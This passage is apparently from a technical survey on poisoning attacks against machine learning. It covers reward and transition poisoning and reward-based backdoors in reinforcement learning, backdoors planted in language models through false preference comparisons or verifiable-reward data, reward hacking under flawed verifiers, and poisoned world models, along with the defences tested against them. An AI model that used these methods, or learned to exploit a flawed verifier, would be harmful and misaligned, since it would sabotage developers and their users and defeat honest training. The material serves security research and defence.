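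Without a cap, the attacker can also concentrate the changes in fewer records. If the agent averages 100 recorded rewards for the first action, lowering ten of them by just over 4 has the same effect as lowering all of them by just over 0.4. However, a reward of about −3 is easy to spot where 1.0 is normal.

### Installing a policy of the attacker's choice

The same reasoning extends to agents with many states, whose actions have later consequences. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied a victim that learns from stored records, each giving a state, an action, a reward and the next state. From these records, the victim averages the rewards for each action in each state, estimates the transition probabilities and computes the best policy for the resulting model. The attacker knows the records and the method but can change only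 the rewards.

For a finite number of states and actions, this is enough to install any policy at all. The attacker writes down a table of values $Q$ in which the desired action wins in every state. The equation above, rearranged, gives the one reward function that produces this table:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s,a)}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Here $V(s')$ is the highest value in the table for state $s'$. The attacker then writes these rewards into the records. Finding the table that requires the smallest change to the rewards is a convex problem, which a computer can solve exactly, so the nesting that makes poisoning a deep network laborious gives this simpler learner little protection. Let $G$ be the largest amount by which another action's value exceeds the desired action's in any state, plus the attacker's chosen safety margin. Ma and colleagues show that the largest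 change the best attack makes to any single reward lies between $\frac{1-\gamma}{2}G$ and $\frac{1+\gamma}{2}G$.

In one experiment, a simulated vehicle was meant to learn from 400 records to drive to one point, but an attacker changed the rewards in the records so that it drove to another. The changes were only 0.65 per cent as large as the rewards themselves, measuring each by the square root of its sum of squares. The vehicle used a linear controller, which can't represent every policy, so the attacker had to choose a target policy that the controller could learn.

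A change to the rewards matters only if it changes which policy is best. Developers sometimes use reward shaping, which adjusts rewards to speed up learning without altering the best policy. In a two-state test by Ma and colleagues, shaping lowered the reward for both actions by 1, and the agent's choice stayed the same. The attack instead swapped the two rewards, which reversed the agent's choice.

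An attacker may find it easier to change where an agent's actions lead than to change the rewards for them. In a stock-control system, for instance, the next state depends on supply and demand, which other traders can influence. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compares the two kinds of attack on agents that maximise their average reward. An attacker who changes the rewards can always make the agent adopt the target policy, but changing the transitions sometimes cannot achieve this. If every action brings the same reward in every state, for example, it makes no difference where the actions lead. When an attack on transitions is possible, one method is to find the state with the lowest expected reward under the target policy and make every unwanted action more likely to lead there. In a simulation with four states, attacking the transitions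 became impossible once the attacker required the target policy to beat the alternatives by more than 0.85 in average reward.

Rakhsha and colleagues also attacked agents that learn while acting. They worsened the rewards and transitions only for actions the attacker did not want the agent to take. A competent learner takes inferior actions less and less often, so the average amount the attacker changes per step falls towards zero. In their simulations, attacks that also altered the desired actions required about the same amount of change at every step. The attacker needs to know the environment but not the agent's learning algorithm.

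### Thresholds and speed

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied how much an attacker who intercepts each reward must change it to mislead the agent. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values and updates one entry after each step. If each change is at most $\Delta$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the estimates can end up at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ away from the true values, because small changes repeated at every step add up. The attacker can reverse the ranking of two actions only if these shifts are large enough to close the gap between their values.

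This leads to the same two factors as before, with $G$ now the target policy's shortfall in its worst state. If $\Delta$ is below $\frac{1-\gamma}{2}G$, the attacker cannot enforce the target policy in the long run. If $\Delta$ is above $\frac{1+\gamma}{2}G$, a successful attack exists. With no future rewards, $\gamma$ is 0 and both thresholds equal half the gap, which is the 0.2 of the two-action example. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same gap of 0.4, the thresholds are 0.02 and 0.38, and the theory does not cover values of $\Delta$ between them. Zhang and colleagues also give a stricter safety condition. If $\Delta$ is below a threshold set by the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, the agent eventually learns the correct policy whatever the attacker does.

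In a test environment with five states arranged in a row, the thresholds were 0.0069 and 0.132. Attacks found by computer search still succeeded with a cap of 0.1, so reaching the upper threshold is sufficient for an attack but not necessary.

How fast the attack works depends on whether the attacker tracks the agent's progress. A non-adaptive attacker fixes the false rewards in advance and waits for the agent to reach every relevant state by random exploration, which can take time exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attacker reads the agent's current table of values, rewards the agent for moving towards a target state, trains it to take the desired action there, and then moves on to the next target. Zhang and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time in environments such as grids, provided the cap is large and the attacker has few target states.

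A hand-built adaptive attack took about 30 rounds to enforce the target policy, while a hand-built non-adaptive one took about 9,430. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the adaptive attack had a cap of 1 and the non-adaptive one had a cap of 0.2. A fairer test gave all attacks a cap of 2 on rows of 3 to 12 states. As the number of states increased, the time taken grew roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack and linearly for the adaptive attacks. At a cap of 0.1, adapting to the agent's progress gave no advantage.

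### Backdoors planted through rewards

An agent that always follows the attacker's policy will probably fail its tests. A backdoor avoids this by changing the agent's behaviour only when a trigger appears. TrojDRL, an early backdoor attack from 2019, inserts a trigger into some of the agent's training observations. It then replaces the reward with +1 if the agent takes the attacker's chosen action and −1 otherwise.

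Fixed rewards like these fail when the consequences of an action are large. Suppose the chosen action ends the episode, while the alternative earns 1 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, those later rewards are worth 9, and a bonus or penalty of 1 cannot outweigh them. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, solve this with a reward that cancels the future. When the trigger is present and the agent takes action $a$, the reward becomes

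$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $a^+$ is the attacker's chosen action, the first term is 1 if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise, and $V(s')$ is the value of the state that follows. The agent's later rewards add $\gamma V(s')$ back, so its total is simply 1 for obeying and 0 for anything else. A second correction, to the reward one step earlier, keeps the poisoned moments from changing how the agent values its ordinary behaviour. The attacker doesn't know $V$, but can estimate it by waiting until an episode ends and adding up the rewards that followed.

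Rathbun and colleagues prove that an agent that learns optimally under these rewards always obeys the trigger and still performs its original task optimally. In six environments, including driving, robot navigation and simulated bitcoin trading, the trigger worked 100 per cent of the time, and the agents earned at least 96.5 per cent of the reward of an unpoisoned agent. The attack paused whenever the trigger was already working every time, which reduced the poisoned share of training steps to 0.001 per cent in the Atari game Breakout and 0.0006 per cent in the trading task. The attacker needs control over the victim's training process.

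In *BadRL*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2024) reached similar rates by choosing when to attack. They estimated how much future reward the agent would lose by taking the attacker's chosen action in each state, and poisoned only the states where the loss was greatest. They also adjusted the trigger so that learning it interfered as little as possible with learning the task. In four Atari games, the trigger worked every time after they poisoned 0.002 or 0.003 per cent of training steps. Their attacker has a simulator of the victim's environment and can override the agent's actions during training.

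These results don't give a reliable ranking of the attacks. The SleeperNets experiments used a weaker version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger, which worked only 47.2 per cent of the time in the Atari game Q\*bert, where Cui and colleagues had reported 100 per cent for the full version. TrojDRL's success rate in Breakout is about 27 per cent in one paper and 99.8 per cent in the other, even though the higher figure is for a version that cannot override actions. The papers also measured success differently. The SleeperNets tests put the trigger on every observation, while Cui and colleagues counted only the states they had chosen to attack.

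A more basic weakness of SleeperNets is that the reward it needs can be arbitrarily large. In Q\*bert, where rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced values from −5 to +6. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) point out in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that a one-line check would catch these values. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes most of the poison. In the example above, a clipped reward of 1 for the chosen action is again weighed against future rewards worth 9.

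Their inception attack keeps every reward within the normal range and falsifies the record of what the agent did. After an episode ends, the attacker looks for moments when the agent's action led to a high return. They insert the trigger into the stored observation and replace the stored action with the one they want the agent to learn. If a car did well by driving straight on, the altered record shows that it saw the trigger and did well by turning right. The agent learns that turning right leads to a high return when the trigger is present. TrojDRL could also force the agent to take the attacker's chosen action during training, but the agent then experienced the real, bad result, so this did not raise the action's value. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the inception attack works under the reward limits, and report a 100 per cent success rate in several environments.

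### Attackers who cannot touch the reward

Many robotics simulators, including the widely used MuJoCo and PyBullet, take an action and return the next state, while the victim's own code computes the reward. A malicious simulator's developer therefore can't see or change the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an attacker can still plant a backdoor.

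Their attack, Daze, occasionally adds a trigger to the state that the simulator returns. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator instead carries out an action the agent would have taken without the trigger, so the agent loses no reward by complying. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices and carries out random actions for several steps. Random actions do badly in almost any task, so the victim's reward function gives the agent a low score. Every reward is correct for what happened in the simulation, but what happened no longer depended on the agent's choices in the normal way.

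The attacker does not need to know what task the victim will train on, because the proof holds for any task in which acting at random is never the best policy. Rathbun and colleagues report that Daze matched or beat attacks with access to the rewards in Atari games and simulated robotics. They also transferred a backdoored policy to a physical robot, which accelerated at an intersection and crashed when the trigger appeared.

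An attacker can also act through another agent in the training environment. Cui and colleagues describe a 2021 attack on competitive games in which one of the opponent's moves triggers the victim to switch to a policy that loses quickly. The attacker can then activate the backdoor just by playing against the victim. Planting the backdoor is much harder, and the SleeperNets paper by Rathbun and colleagues lists total control of the victim's training among the requirements. The paper also mentions adversarial cheap talk, a 2023 attack that influences training through a separate channel of messages to the agent. An opponent that learns to beat an already fixed policy is attacking at inference time, because it doesn't change the victim's training.

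### False comparisons in language-model training

In the usual method for training a language model on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Given a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the reward model $r$ learns by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. This pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores.

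An attacker who works as an annotator can submit prompts that contain a trigger and mark the more harmful answer as better. Most of the data still teaches the reward model to give harmful answers low scores. The reward model can fit both kinds of comparison by treating the trigger as an exception, and the language model may then learn that harmful answers score well when the trigger is present. The language model is trained on the reward model's scores and not directly on the false comparisons, so the attack works only if both models learn the exception.

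Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that corrupted human feedback can make a trained model behave harmfully when it encounters a word such as "SUDO", as *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) recounts. According to *GREAT* (2025), this and related attacks require poisoning 1 to 5 per cent of the data. Attacks can also plant other behaviour. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, which made a model give unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a trigger word. The paper also reports that in PoisonBench, a set of tests for this kind of attack, models often responded to variations of the trigger that they had never seen. *GREAT* deliberately exploits this tendency by planting emotion-based triggers that also work in unseen forms.

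Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. The effect of poisoned comparisons then has to carry through only one round of training. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference data planted a harmful backdoor through DPO, and other work in which flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels was enough to manipulate a model.

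*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a more recent experiment, had less success with far more poison. It poisoned 10 per cent of the pairs so that models would express hostility to AI whenever the topic came up. The models learned the poisoned preference on the training pairs, but it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. The paper attributes this to DPO, which trains the model to rank one answer above another but doesn't necessarily make the preferred answer likely. Suppose the poisoned answer starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and its rival with 1 in 100. If training moves these to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, the poisoned answer now ranks higher, but the model produces it less often than before.

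These percentages don't set a general threshold, because the attacks plant different behaviours and define success differently. A percentage alone also doesn't give the number of poisoned examples, which mattered more than their share of the training data in Souly and colleagues' experiments on pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Verifiable rewards and accidental flaws

For mathematics and code, developers increasingly train language models with verifiable rewards. A program called a verifier checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This removes the need for annotators, but an attacker can still tamper with the training data. *Backdoors in RLVR* reports that mixing a small amount of poisoned data into the training set was enough to plant a trigger that makes the model bypass its safety training.

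Even if no attacker has poisoned it, a verifier may accept certain wrong answers, and the model may learn during training to produce them. This is known as reward hacking. Experiments on reward hacking indicate which verifier errors do the most damage, although they do not measure how well an attack would work.

Random errors do fairly little. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a verifier that accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho_0$ and rejects correct ones at a rate $\rho_1$. If these errors fall at random, a model that answers a share $p$ of problems correctly earns an average reward of

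$$\rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,p$$

This increases with $p$ as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, so a better model still gets more reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites an experiment in which training with up to 20 per cent noise gave a validation reward within one point of that of clean training.

Errors that always favour the same kind of answer are more dangerous. Suppose a verifier accepts any answer in a certain odd format, and a model can solve 60 per cent of the problems honestly. Honest attempts receive an average reward of 0.6 and the odd format receives 1.0. These are the same values as in the two-action example, but the wrong action now has the higher reward. *Wrong the Same Way* found in experiments that reward hacking increased when the same error worked across more prompts. The increase disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so that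 learning on one prompt could not affect the others. Two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. An attacker able to choose the errors would presumably prefer a few that work on every prompt to many scattered ones.

One small edit can produce systematic errors like these. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested verifiers that judge decisions against a written set of rules, and found that a version with one rule missing gave the wrong verdict in 10.1 per cent of 124,416 cases. A rule could be missing because of an outdated file or sabotage, and the effect on training would be the same. The training record might not reveal the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for a fixed verifier in a simplified model of learning, that even the complete record does not help detect wrongly accepted answers.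 The correction it proposes relies on auditing some of the answers independently of the verifier.

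## Corrupting a world model

The Daze simulator changes what really happens to an agent. An attacker can also leave the environment alone and change what the agent predicts will happen. In the equation for optimal behaviour, the attacker puts false transition probabilities $P$ into the agent's world model and leaves the reward $R$ correct. The robot arm still gets its reward for lifting the cup, but its world model now predicts that a firm grip will knock the cup over, so it tries a different movement. Three research groups tested such attacks in simulation and published preprints in June and September 2026.

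### From a false prediction to a bad choice

DreamerV3, one of the agents in these experiments, trains its policy on short imagined futures. At each step, the policy chooses an action, the world model's predictor gives the next internal state, and another component predicts the reward there. Training then adjusts the policy towards actions that led to more predicted reward. When the policy acts in the real environment, it still needs the encoder, which turns each camera image into an internal state, but not the predictor.

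TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel instead plan each time they act, using the cross-entropy method. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each one leads, and keeps the few with the best predicted results. It then draws a new batch similar to those few and repeats the process. After several rounds, it carries out the start of the best plan, observes the new situation and searches again. In one of the three sets of experiments, TD-MPC2 compared 512 sequences at a time, each three steps long.

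Training and search both depend on how the world model ranks the options, so a small error in one option's predicted return can reverse a choice. Suppose the model correctly predicts that two plans will return 10 and 9.5. If an attacker lowers the first prediction to 9.4, the agent picks the worse plan. The model's average accuracy hardly changes, because its other predictions are as accurate as before.

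However, the agent loses only 0.5 through this mistake. If every plan's predicted return is within $e$ of its true return, the plan that looks best is at most $2e$ worse than the best plan. An attacker who has to keep every error small therefore gains little from each decision and needs the losses to add up over an episode. Small errors about single steps can also grow into a larger error about a whole plan, which helps the attacker, because the model feeds each prediction into the next. An attacker who uses a trigger can make the predictions as wrong as necessary in triggered situations, because the victim never tests those.

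### False records in the fine-tuning data

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes SWAAP, an attack that relies on small errors and has no trigger. The intended victim trains a world model on a large dataset and then regularly fine-tunes it on records from its own robots or simulations. The attacker wants the victim's agent to earn less reward overall, and can change the next state in a limited share of these records, perhaps through a compromised logging service. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows the model's architecture, its parameters and the victim's fine-tuning loss, and can collect clean data from a copy of the environment.

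SWAAP has two stages. Both come before the victim's fine-tuning, so both belong to the preparation phase. The attacker begins by searching for a harmful world model. Write $P_\psi$ for a model with parameters $\psi$, and $\pi_\psi$ for the policy that looks best according to that model. The attacker minimises

$$J(P, \pi_\psi) + \lambda\, L(P_\psi, P)$$

where $J(P, \pi_\psi)$ is the return that this policy earns in the real environment, $L$ measures how far the model's predictions are from reality, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. This is another bilevel problem, and the attacker approximates a solution by alternating between a few dozen steps of improving the policy inside the current model and a change to the model that makes the policy do worse in reality.

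The attacker cannot install the harmful model and has to make the victim's own fine-tuning produce something close to it. They pick the records that disagree most with the harmful model and adjust the next states by gradient matching, the method that Geiping and colleagues used on images. The quantity to minimise is

$$(1-\alpha)\big(1 - \cos(g_{\text{poison}}, g_{\text{target}})\big) + \alpha \sum_i \big(\|\tilde s'_i - s'_i\| - \|P_{\psi_0}(s_i,a_i) - s'_i\|\big)^2$$

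The cosine term turns the victim's training step towards the harmful model. In the sum, $s'_i$ is the true next state, $\tilde s'_i$ the false one, and $P_{\psi_0}(s_i,a_i)$ the original model's prediction. Minimising the sum puts each false state about as far from the true one as the model's predictions usually are, so a developer who compares the records with those predictions sees nothing odd. A higher $\alpha$ makes the attack harder to notice but usually weaker.

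Hu and colleagues tested SWAAP on TD-MPC2 in 12 simulated tasks, such as making a humanoid walk or a robot arm push an object. The victim was trained on a million records and then fine-tuned on 5,000 more, of which the attacker changed up to 500. Average return fell in every task, by 4 to 25 per cent. A simulated dog's score for running, for example, dropped from 637 to 478. In that task, the average gap between the records and the clean model's predictions rose only from 5.1 to 5.2 per cent.

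Some of this damage does not require a carefully chosen target. Replacing the harmful model with randomly perturbed predictions lowered the return in the pushing task from 1,784 to 1,476, while SWAAP lowered it only to 1,641. SWAAP did more damage than random changes in ten of the twelve tasks, though in one of them the difference was only three points. Its advantage was clearer at a lower setting of $\alpha$, where the attacker cares less about stealth. The humanoid's walking score then fell from about 870 to 521, with large variation between episodes, compared with a fall to 775 in the main results.

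SWAAP's altered records are harder to detect than their effect. The attack uses no trigger, so the harm appears in ordinary tests, and a developer who compared the agent's return before and after fine-tuning would notice many of the drops. The fine-tuned model's predictions also get worse. In the pushing task, its average error on new data rose from 8 to 17 per cent.

More clean data weakened the attack. With 500 altered records each time, the humanoid scored 521 after fine-tuning on 5,000 records and 679 after 25,000. Souly and colleagues found that clean data barely diluted backdoors in language models. The results probably differ because clean records directly correct a general loss of performance, while clean text contains no examples of what should follow a trigger.

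The main experiments also let the attacker edit the model's encoded states, although real logs may contain raw sensor data. In a preliminary test without this advantage, the attacker prepared raw records using a model trained on one task, and the victim fine-tuned a different, multi-task model. Return in a football task fell from 1,380 to 1,115, but scores varied by about 400 points, so this is weak evidence. In another small trial, altering 15 per cent of the data reduced the success rate of DINO-WM, an image-based planner, from 92 to 77 per cent.

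### A poisoned checkpoint

A company that cannot afford to train a world model may download one, as many companies already do with language models. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a world model checkpoint (a saved set of parameters) and then has no further access. The victim supplies the data, the reward function and the controller (the policy or planner that picks actions). The trigger never appears before deployment, so the attacker cannot teach the controller to respond to it and must instead rely on the world model to lead the victim's own training or search to the attacker's chosen action.

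Against a victim who trains a policy in imagination, the attacker sets up two points in the model's internal state space, an anchor $z^*$ and a trap $z^{\text{trap}}$. Writing $a^*$ for the chosen action, the attacker adds these terms to the model's ordinary training loss:

$$\|e(T(o)) - z^*\|^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\|f^{(k)}(z^*, a^*) - z^*\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{a\neq a^*}\|f(z^*, a) - z^{\text{trap}}\|^2$$

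Here $T(o)$ is a camera image with the trigger added, $e$ is the encoder, $f$ is the predictor, and $f^{(k)}$ means $k$ predictions in a row. From left to right, the terms make the encoder turn every triggered image into the anchor, keep the imagined agent at the anchor as long as it repeats $a^*$, and send it to the trap if it takes any other action. A further term makes the trap hard to leave.

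The anchor is a running average of ordinary internal states, so the victim's policy will pass near it in imagination. Suppose each step at the anchor earns a predicted reward of 0.5 and the trap earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, repeating $a^*$ has a discounted return of 5, while any other action returns 0.5, so the policy learns from clean data to take $a^*$ at the anchor. At deployment, the trigger makes the encoder output the anchor, and the policy takes $a^*$.

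A planner has no learned response to the anchor, because it searches again each time it acts. For planners, Riaño and colleagues replace the trap with a differentiable imitation of the planner's search. They train the world model until this imitation selects $a^*$ whenever the trigger is present. The attacker needs to know whether the victim will train a policy or use a planner, but not the victim's goal or reward function.

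On a simulated two-legged walker, a policy trained with the poisoned DreamerV3 checkpoint scored 961 without the trigger, about the same as with a clean checkpoint, but 42 when the trigger was present. All six joints followed the attacker's action. A four-legged robot was harder to take over. Its score without the trigger fell from 697 to 519, which a careful buyer might notice, and only 8 of its 12 action dimensions followed the attacker.

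For the planner, LeWorldModel, the success rate on clean inputs fell by 1 to 8 percentage points across four tasks. Riaño and colleagues measured the attacker's control by the cosine between the agent's action and the attacker's chosen direction, which is 1 when the two align and about 0 when they are unrelated. With the trigger present, the cosine averaged between 0.69 and 0.95. In an arm-reaching task, it fell from 0.95 to 0.14 when they left out the imitation of the search.

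An unfamiliar patch in the image can also disturb a clean model. In the reaching task, the red trigger patch cut a clean planner's success rate from 81 to 52 per cent, so this disturbance accounts for part of the poisoned planner's fall from 78 to 11 per cent. But the clean planner's actions did not shift towards the attacker's choice, and the patch had much less effect on clean models in the other tasks.

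The attacker had only partial control when the victim trained for a different task from the attacker's. When the trigger appeared, the score of a policy trained to run, using the checkpoint poisoned for walking, still fell from 445 to 40, but two of its six joints moved in the opposite direction to the one the attacker chose. An attacker who does not know the victim's task can probably still sabotage the policy but may not be able to dictate its exact movements.

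The effect stopped when the trigger disappeared. In one test of the reaching task, the patch was visible only from step 100 to step 199. The cosine was 0.02 before the patch appeared, 0.88 while it was visible and 0.06 afterwards, and the arm then completed its task.

### An effect that outlasts the trigger

In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also plant a backdoor in a published world model, but their victim deploys it with the attacker's controller instead of training a new one. The attacker trains a complete clean agent, then freezes its controller and changes only the world model. The attacker therefore knows exactly which controller the false predictions have to mislead.

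If the decision module is a policy, the attacker measures how far the agent's action in a triggered scene is from the attacker's target action, and passes that error back through the frozen policy to adjust the world model. The error can't be passed back through a planner's search, so the attacker compares plans that differ only in their first action, and adjusts the world model until the plan that starts with the target action scores higher than the best alternatives by a set margin. Two more training objectives keep the agent's behaviour normal in scenes without the trigger and make it keep taking the target action in the steps after the trigger disappears.

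The trigger is a magenta sphere in the scene, which the agent sees through its ordinary camera. Huang and colleagues call the trigger physical because the attacker does not edit the image after the camera captures it. The sphere, the camera and the robots were all simulated.

The sphere was visible for about 16 per cent of each episode, starting halfway through. Huang and colleagues measured the distance between the agent's action and the action the attacker wanted, with 0 for a perfect match. In two standard control tasks, the average distance for unpoisoned agents was about 0.95. While the sphere was visible, poisoning reduced it to 0.03 for both DreamerV3 and a related agent, R2-Dreamer. After the sphere disappeared, the distance was still 0.14 for DreamerV3 and 0.03 for R2-Dreamer. The average clean score did not fall by more than 1.2 per cent on any benchmark, and on several it rose.

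TD-MPC2, by contrast, had a distance of 0.22 on the same tasks while the sphere was visible and 0.87 afterwards, which is almost the same as without poisoning. The Dreamer agents carry an internal state from one step to the next, which can preserve a trace of the sphere, while TD-MPC2 plans from a short window of recent images. In one task, showing the sphere briefly in mid-episode cut TD-MPC2's return by 18 per cent, and keeping it visible throughout cut the return by 99.8 per cent.

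Memory alone does not make the effect last. In Riaño and colleagues' walking test, where the attacker had not trained for persistence, DreamerV3 also returned to normal after the trigger. When Huang and colleagues removed the objective for the steps after the trigger, DreamerV3's distance after exposure in one task rose from 0.008 to 0.80.

Their evidence on task failure is weaker than their evidence on actions, because each condition had only ten episodes. In two tasks with simulated muscles and joints, the sphere reduced even the unpoisoned R2-Dreamer's success rate by 25 per cent on average, compared with 50 per cent for the poisoned version. The backdoor was also sensitive to the sphere's position. Moving it 2 centimetres in a drawer-opening task raised the distance from 0.31 to as much as 0.51, although the success rate still fell by at least two thirds. Huang and colleagues did not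 test real lighting or movement, which could make the trigger less reliable.

### Access to data and access to the model

| | Hu and colleagues (SWAAP) | Riaño and colleagues | Huang and colleagues (TrojanWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Up to 10% of fine-tuning records in the main tests | The published checkpoint | The published checkpoint, with a known decision module |
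| What the victim does next | Fine-tunes the world model | Trains a new policy or runs a planner | Deploys the agent with its original decision module |
| Goal | Lower return | A chosen action | A chosen action |
| Trigger | None | A change to the camera image | An object in the scene |
| Duration | Continuous after fine-tuning | While the trigger is visible | Can continue after the trigger in agents with memory |

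An attacker may be able to write to a robot's logs without being able to replace its world model, or publish a checkpoint without ever seeing a customer's data. Control of the checkpoint is much more powerful. When Hu and colleagues installed their harmful model directly, the humanoid's walking score fell to 307, compared with 775 when they could act only through the data. They tried only to reduce performance, not to make the agent take a chosen action. An attacker with neither kind of access can still try to mislead a clean world model through its inputs, which is an inference-time attack.

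Checkpoint attacks depend on victims downloading world models, and few are available so far. Riaño and colleagues say they used DreamerV3 and LeWorldModel because few developers have published world models together with a complete, working control system. They expect reuse to grow as models become more expensive to train. None of the three groups tested a large video world model or a physical robot. Both September papers cite SWAAP, but neither reran it.

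### Repairs and their cost in clean performance

Hu and colleagues tested defences that screen the fine-tuning data. One detector adds up the unusually large gaps between recorded and predicted states along a trajectory and flags the trajectory if the total is too high. In the pushing task, they set it to wrongly flag 6 per cent of clean trajectories. It caught 40 per cent of the poisoned ones when the attacker put little weight on stealth, but only 8 per cent at the attack's main setting.

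Another defence, TRIM, repeatedly discards the records that disagree most with a reference model and trains on the rest. When TRIM discarded a fifth of the data, the attack did more damage, and the humanoid's walking score fell to 183, compared with 521 without TRIM. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM threw out clean records and so gave the false ones more influence.

A victim who suspects a checkpoint can try to repair it with trusted data, even without knowing the trigger. The table shows scores for some of the repairs in the two September papers. The triggered scores for TrojanWorld were calculated from the reported percentage losses.

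| Attack and task | Repair | Clean score | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riaño and colleagues, arm reaching | None | 78% | 11% |
| | Clean fine-tuning | 81% | 8% |
| | Attention distillation | 67% | 5% |
| | Adversarial pruning, 80% | 32% | 16% |
| Riaño and colleagues, walking | None | 961 | 42 |
| | Mild fine-tuning | 952 | 17 |
| | Aggressive fine-tuning | 648 | 670 |
| Huang and colleagues, finger spinning | None | 654 | about 325 |
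| | Fine-pruning, 15% | 614 | about 440 |
| | SHINE | 438 | about 200 |
| | Neural Cleanse | 653 | about 324 |

Ordinary fine-tuning preserved clean performance but left the backdoor usable. In the reaching task, it reduced the share of triggered steps that closely followed the attacker's action from 95 to 39 per cent. The arm still succeeded only 8 per cent of the time when the trigger patch was present, compared with 52 per cent for a clean model facing the same patch. Clean data contain no triggered images, so fine-tuning on them does little to correct the model's response to the trigger.

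Fine-tuning with a learning rate 30 times higher removed the effect in the walking task but lowered the clean score by about a third. With less clean data, it reduced the clean score to 52. It also ruined a checkpoint that had no backdoor, cutting its score to 156, so a victim could not safely use it as a routine precaution.

The pruning and distillation methods come from work on image classifiers. Attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. Adversarial pruning removes the units that most harm clean predictions when disturbed. Fine-pruning removes units that are mostly inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. Against TrojanWorld, fine-pruning greatly weakened the lasting effect, raising the distance after exposure from 0.008 to 0.53, but the agent still followed the attacker almost perfectly while the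 sphere was visible.

SHINE, which looks for the features behind suspicious decisions and retrains the agent to rely on them less, reduced the clean score by a third and did not weaken the attack. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and filter it out, had almost no effect on either the clean score or the attack. Huang and colleagues tested all three defences on a single task, using their own adaptations for world models.

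Riaño and colleagues also tried to detect the trigger at deployment. Their detector blends each camera image with eight clean ones and checks whether the planner keeps choosing the same action, which suggests that a trigger is overriding the rest of the scene. It detected the red patch perfectly but needs nine planning runs for every decision, which is too slow for real-time control. A version that needs less computation, because it checks only the encoder's output, worked equally well until they retrained the backdoor so that blended images produced normal encoder outputs. The detector then did no better than chance, and the attack still took control in 96 per cent of triggered episodes.

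Even a reliable detector is useful only if the agent has a safe action to fall back on. An image classifier can refuse to answer, but a walking robot still has to move its legs somehow.

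## Steering a deployed model through its inputs

An attacker who cannot change a model's training data, rewards or parameters can often still carry out an evasion attack by choosing part of the deployed model's input. The attacker searches for a small change that produces a wrong answer, using the same mathematics as training. They calculate how the loss changes with each feature of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, and adjust the input to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower it.

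### Projected gradient descent

The standard method repeats one short calculation. Take an input $x$ with the correct label $y$, and suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. Starting from $x_0 = x$, each step is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_{\hat\theta}(x_k), y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ has one entry per feature, which is positive if increasing that feature would raise the loss. The attacker keeps only the signs, so every feature moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Some features may now lie more than $\varepsilon$ from their original values. The projection $\Pi$ moves these back to the edge of the allowed range, and the attacker then repeats the step with a new gradient.

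This method is called projected gradient descent, although the version above increases the loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer $y'$ instead lowers the loss on $y'$. Several small steps usually work better than one big one because the gradient of a deep network changes as the input moves. The search can get stuck, so attackers often restart it from different random points within the allowed range. Each step needs only one run of the model and one backward pass to get the gradient.

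### Why small changes add up

Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 features by a weight and adding up the results. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has that many features. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises every feature that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every feature that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the score, but together they add

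$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$$

If the model labels inputs with scores below 0 "malicious" and those above 0 "benign", an input with a score of −0.8 now passes as benign. With 100 features instead of 10,000, the same change per feature would move the score by only 0.01.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each feature goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. A model can therefore be stable when a developer tests it on noisy inputs and still fail against an attacker who knows which way to push each feature.

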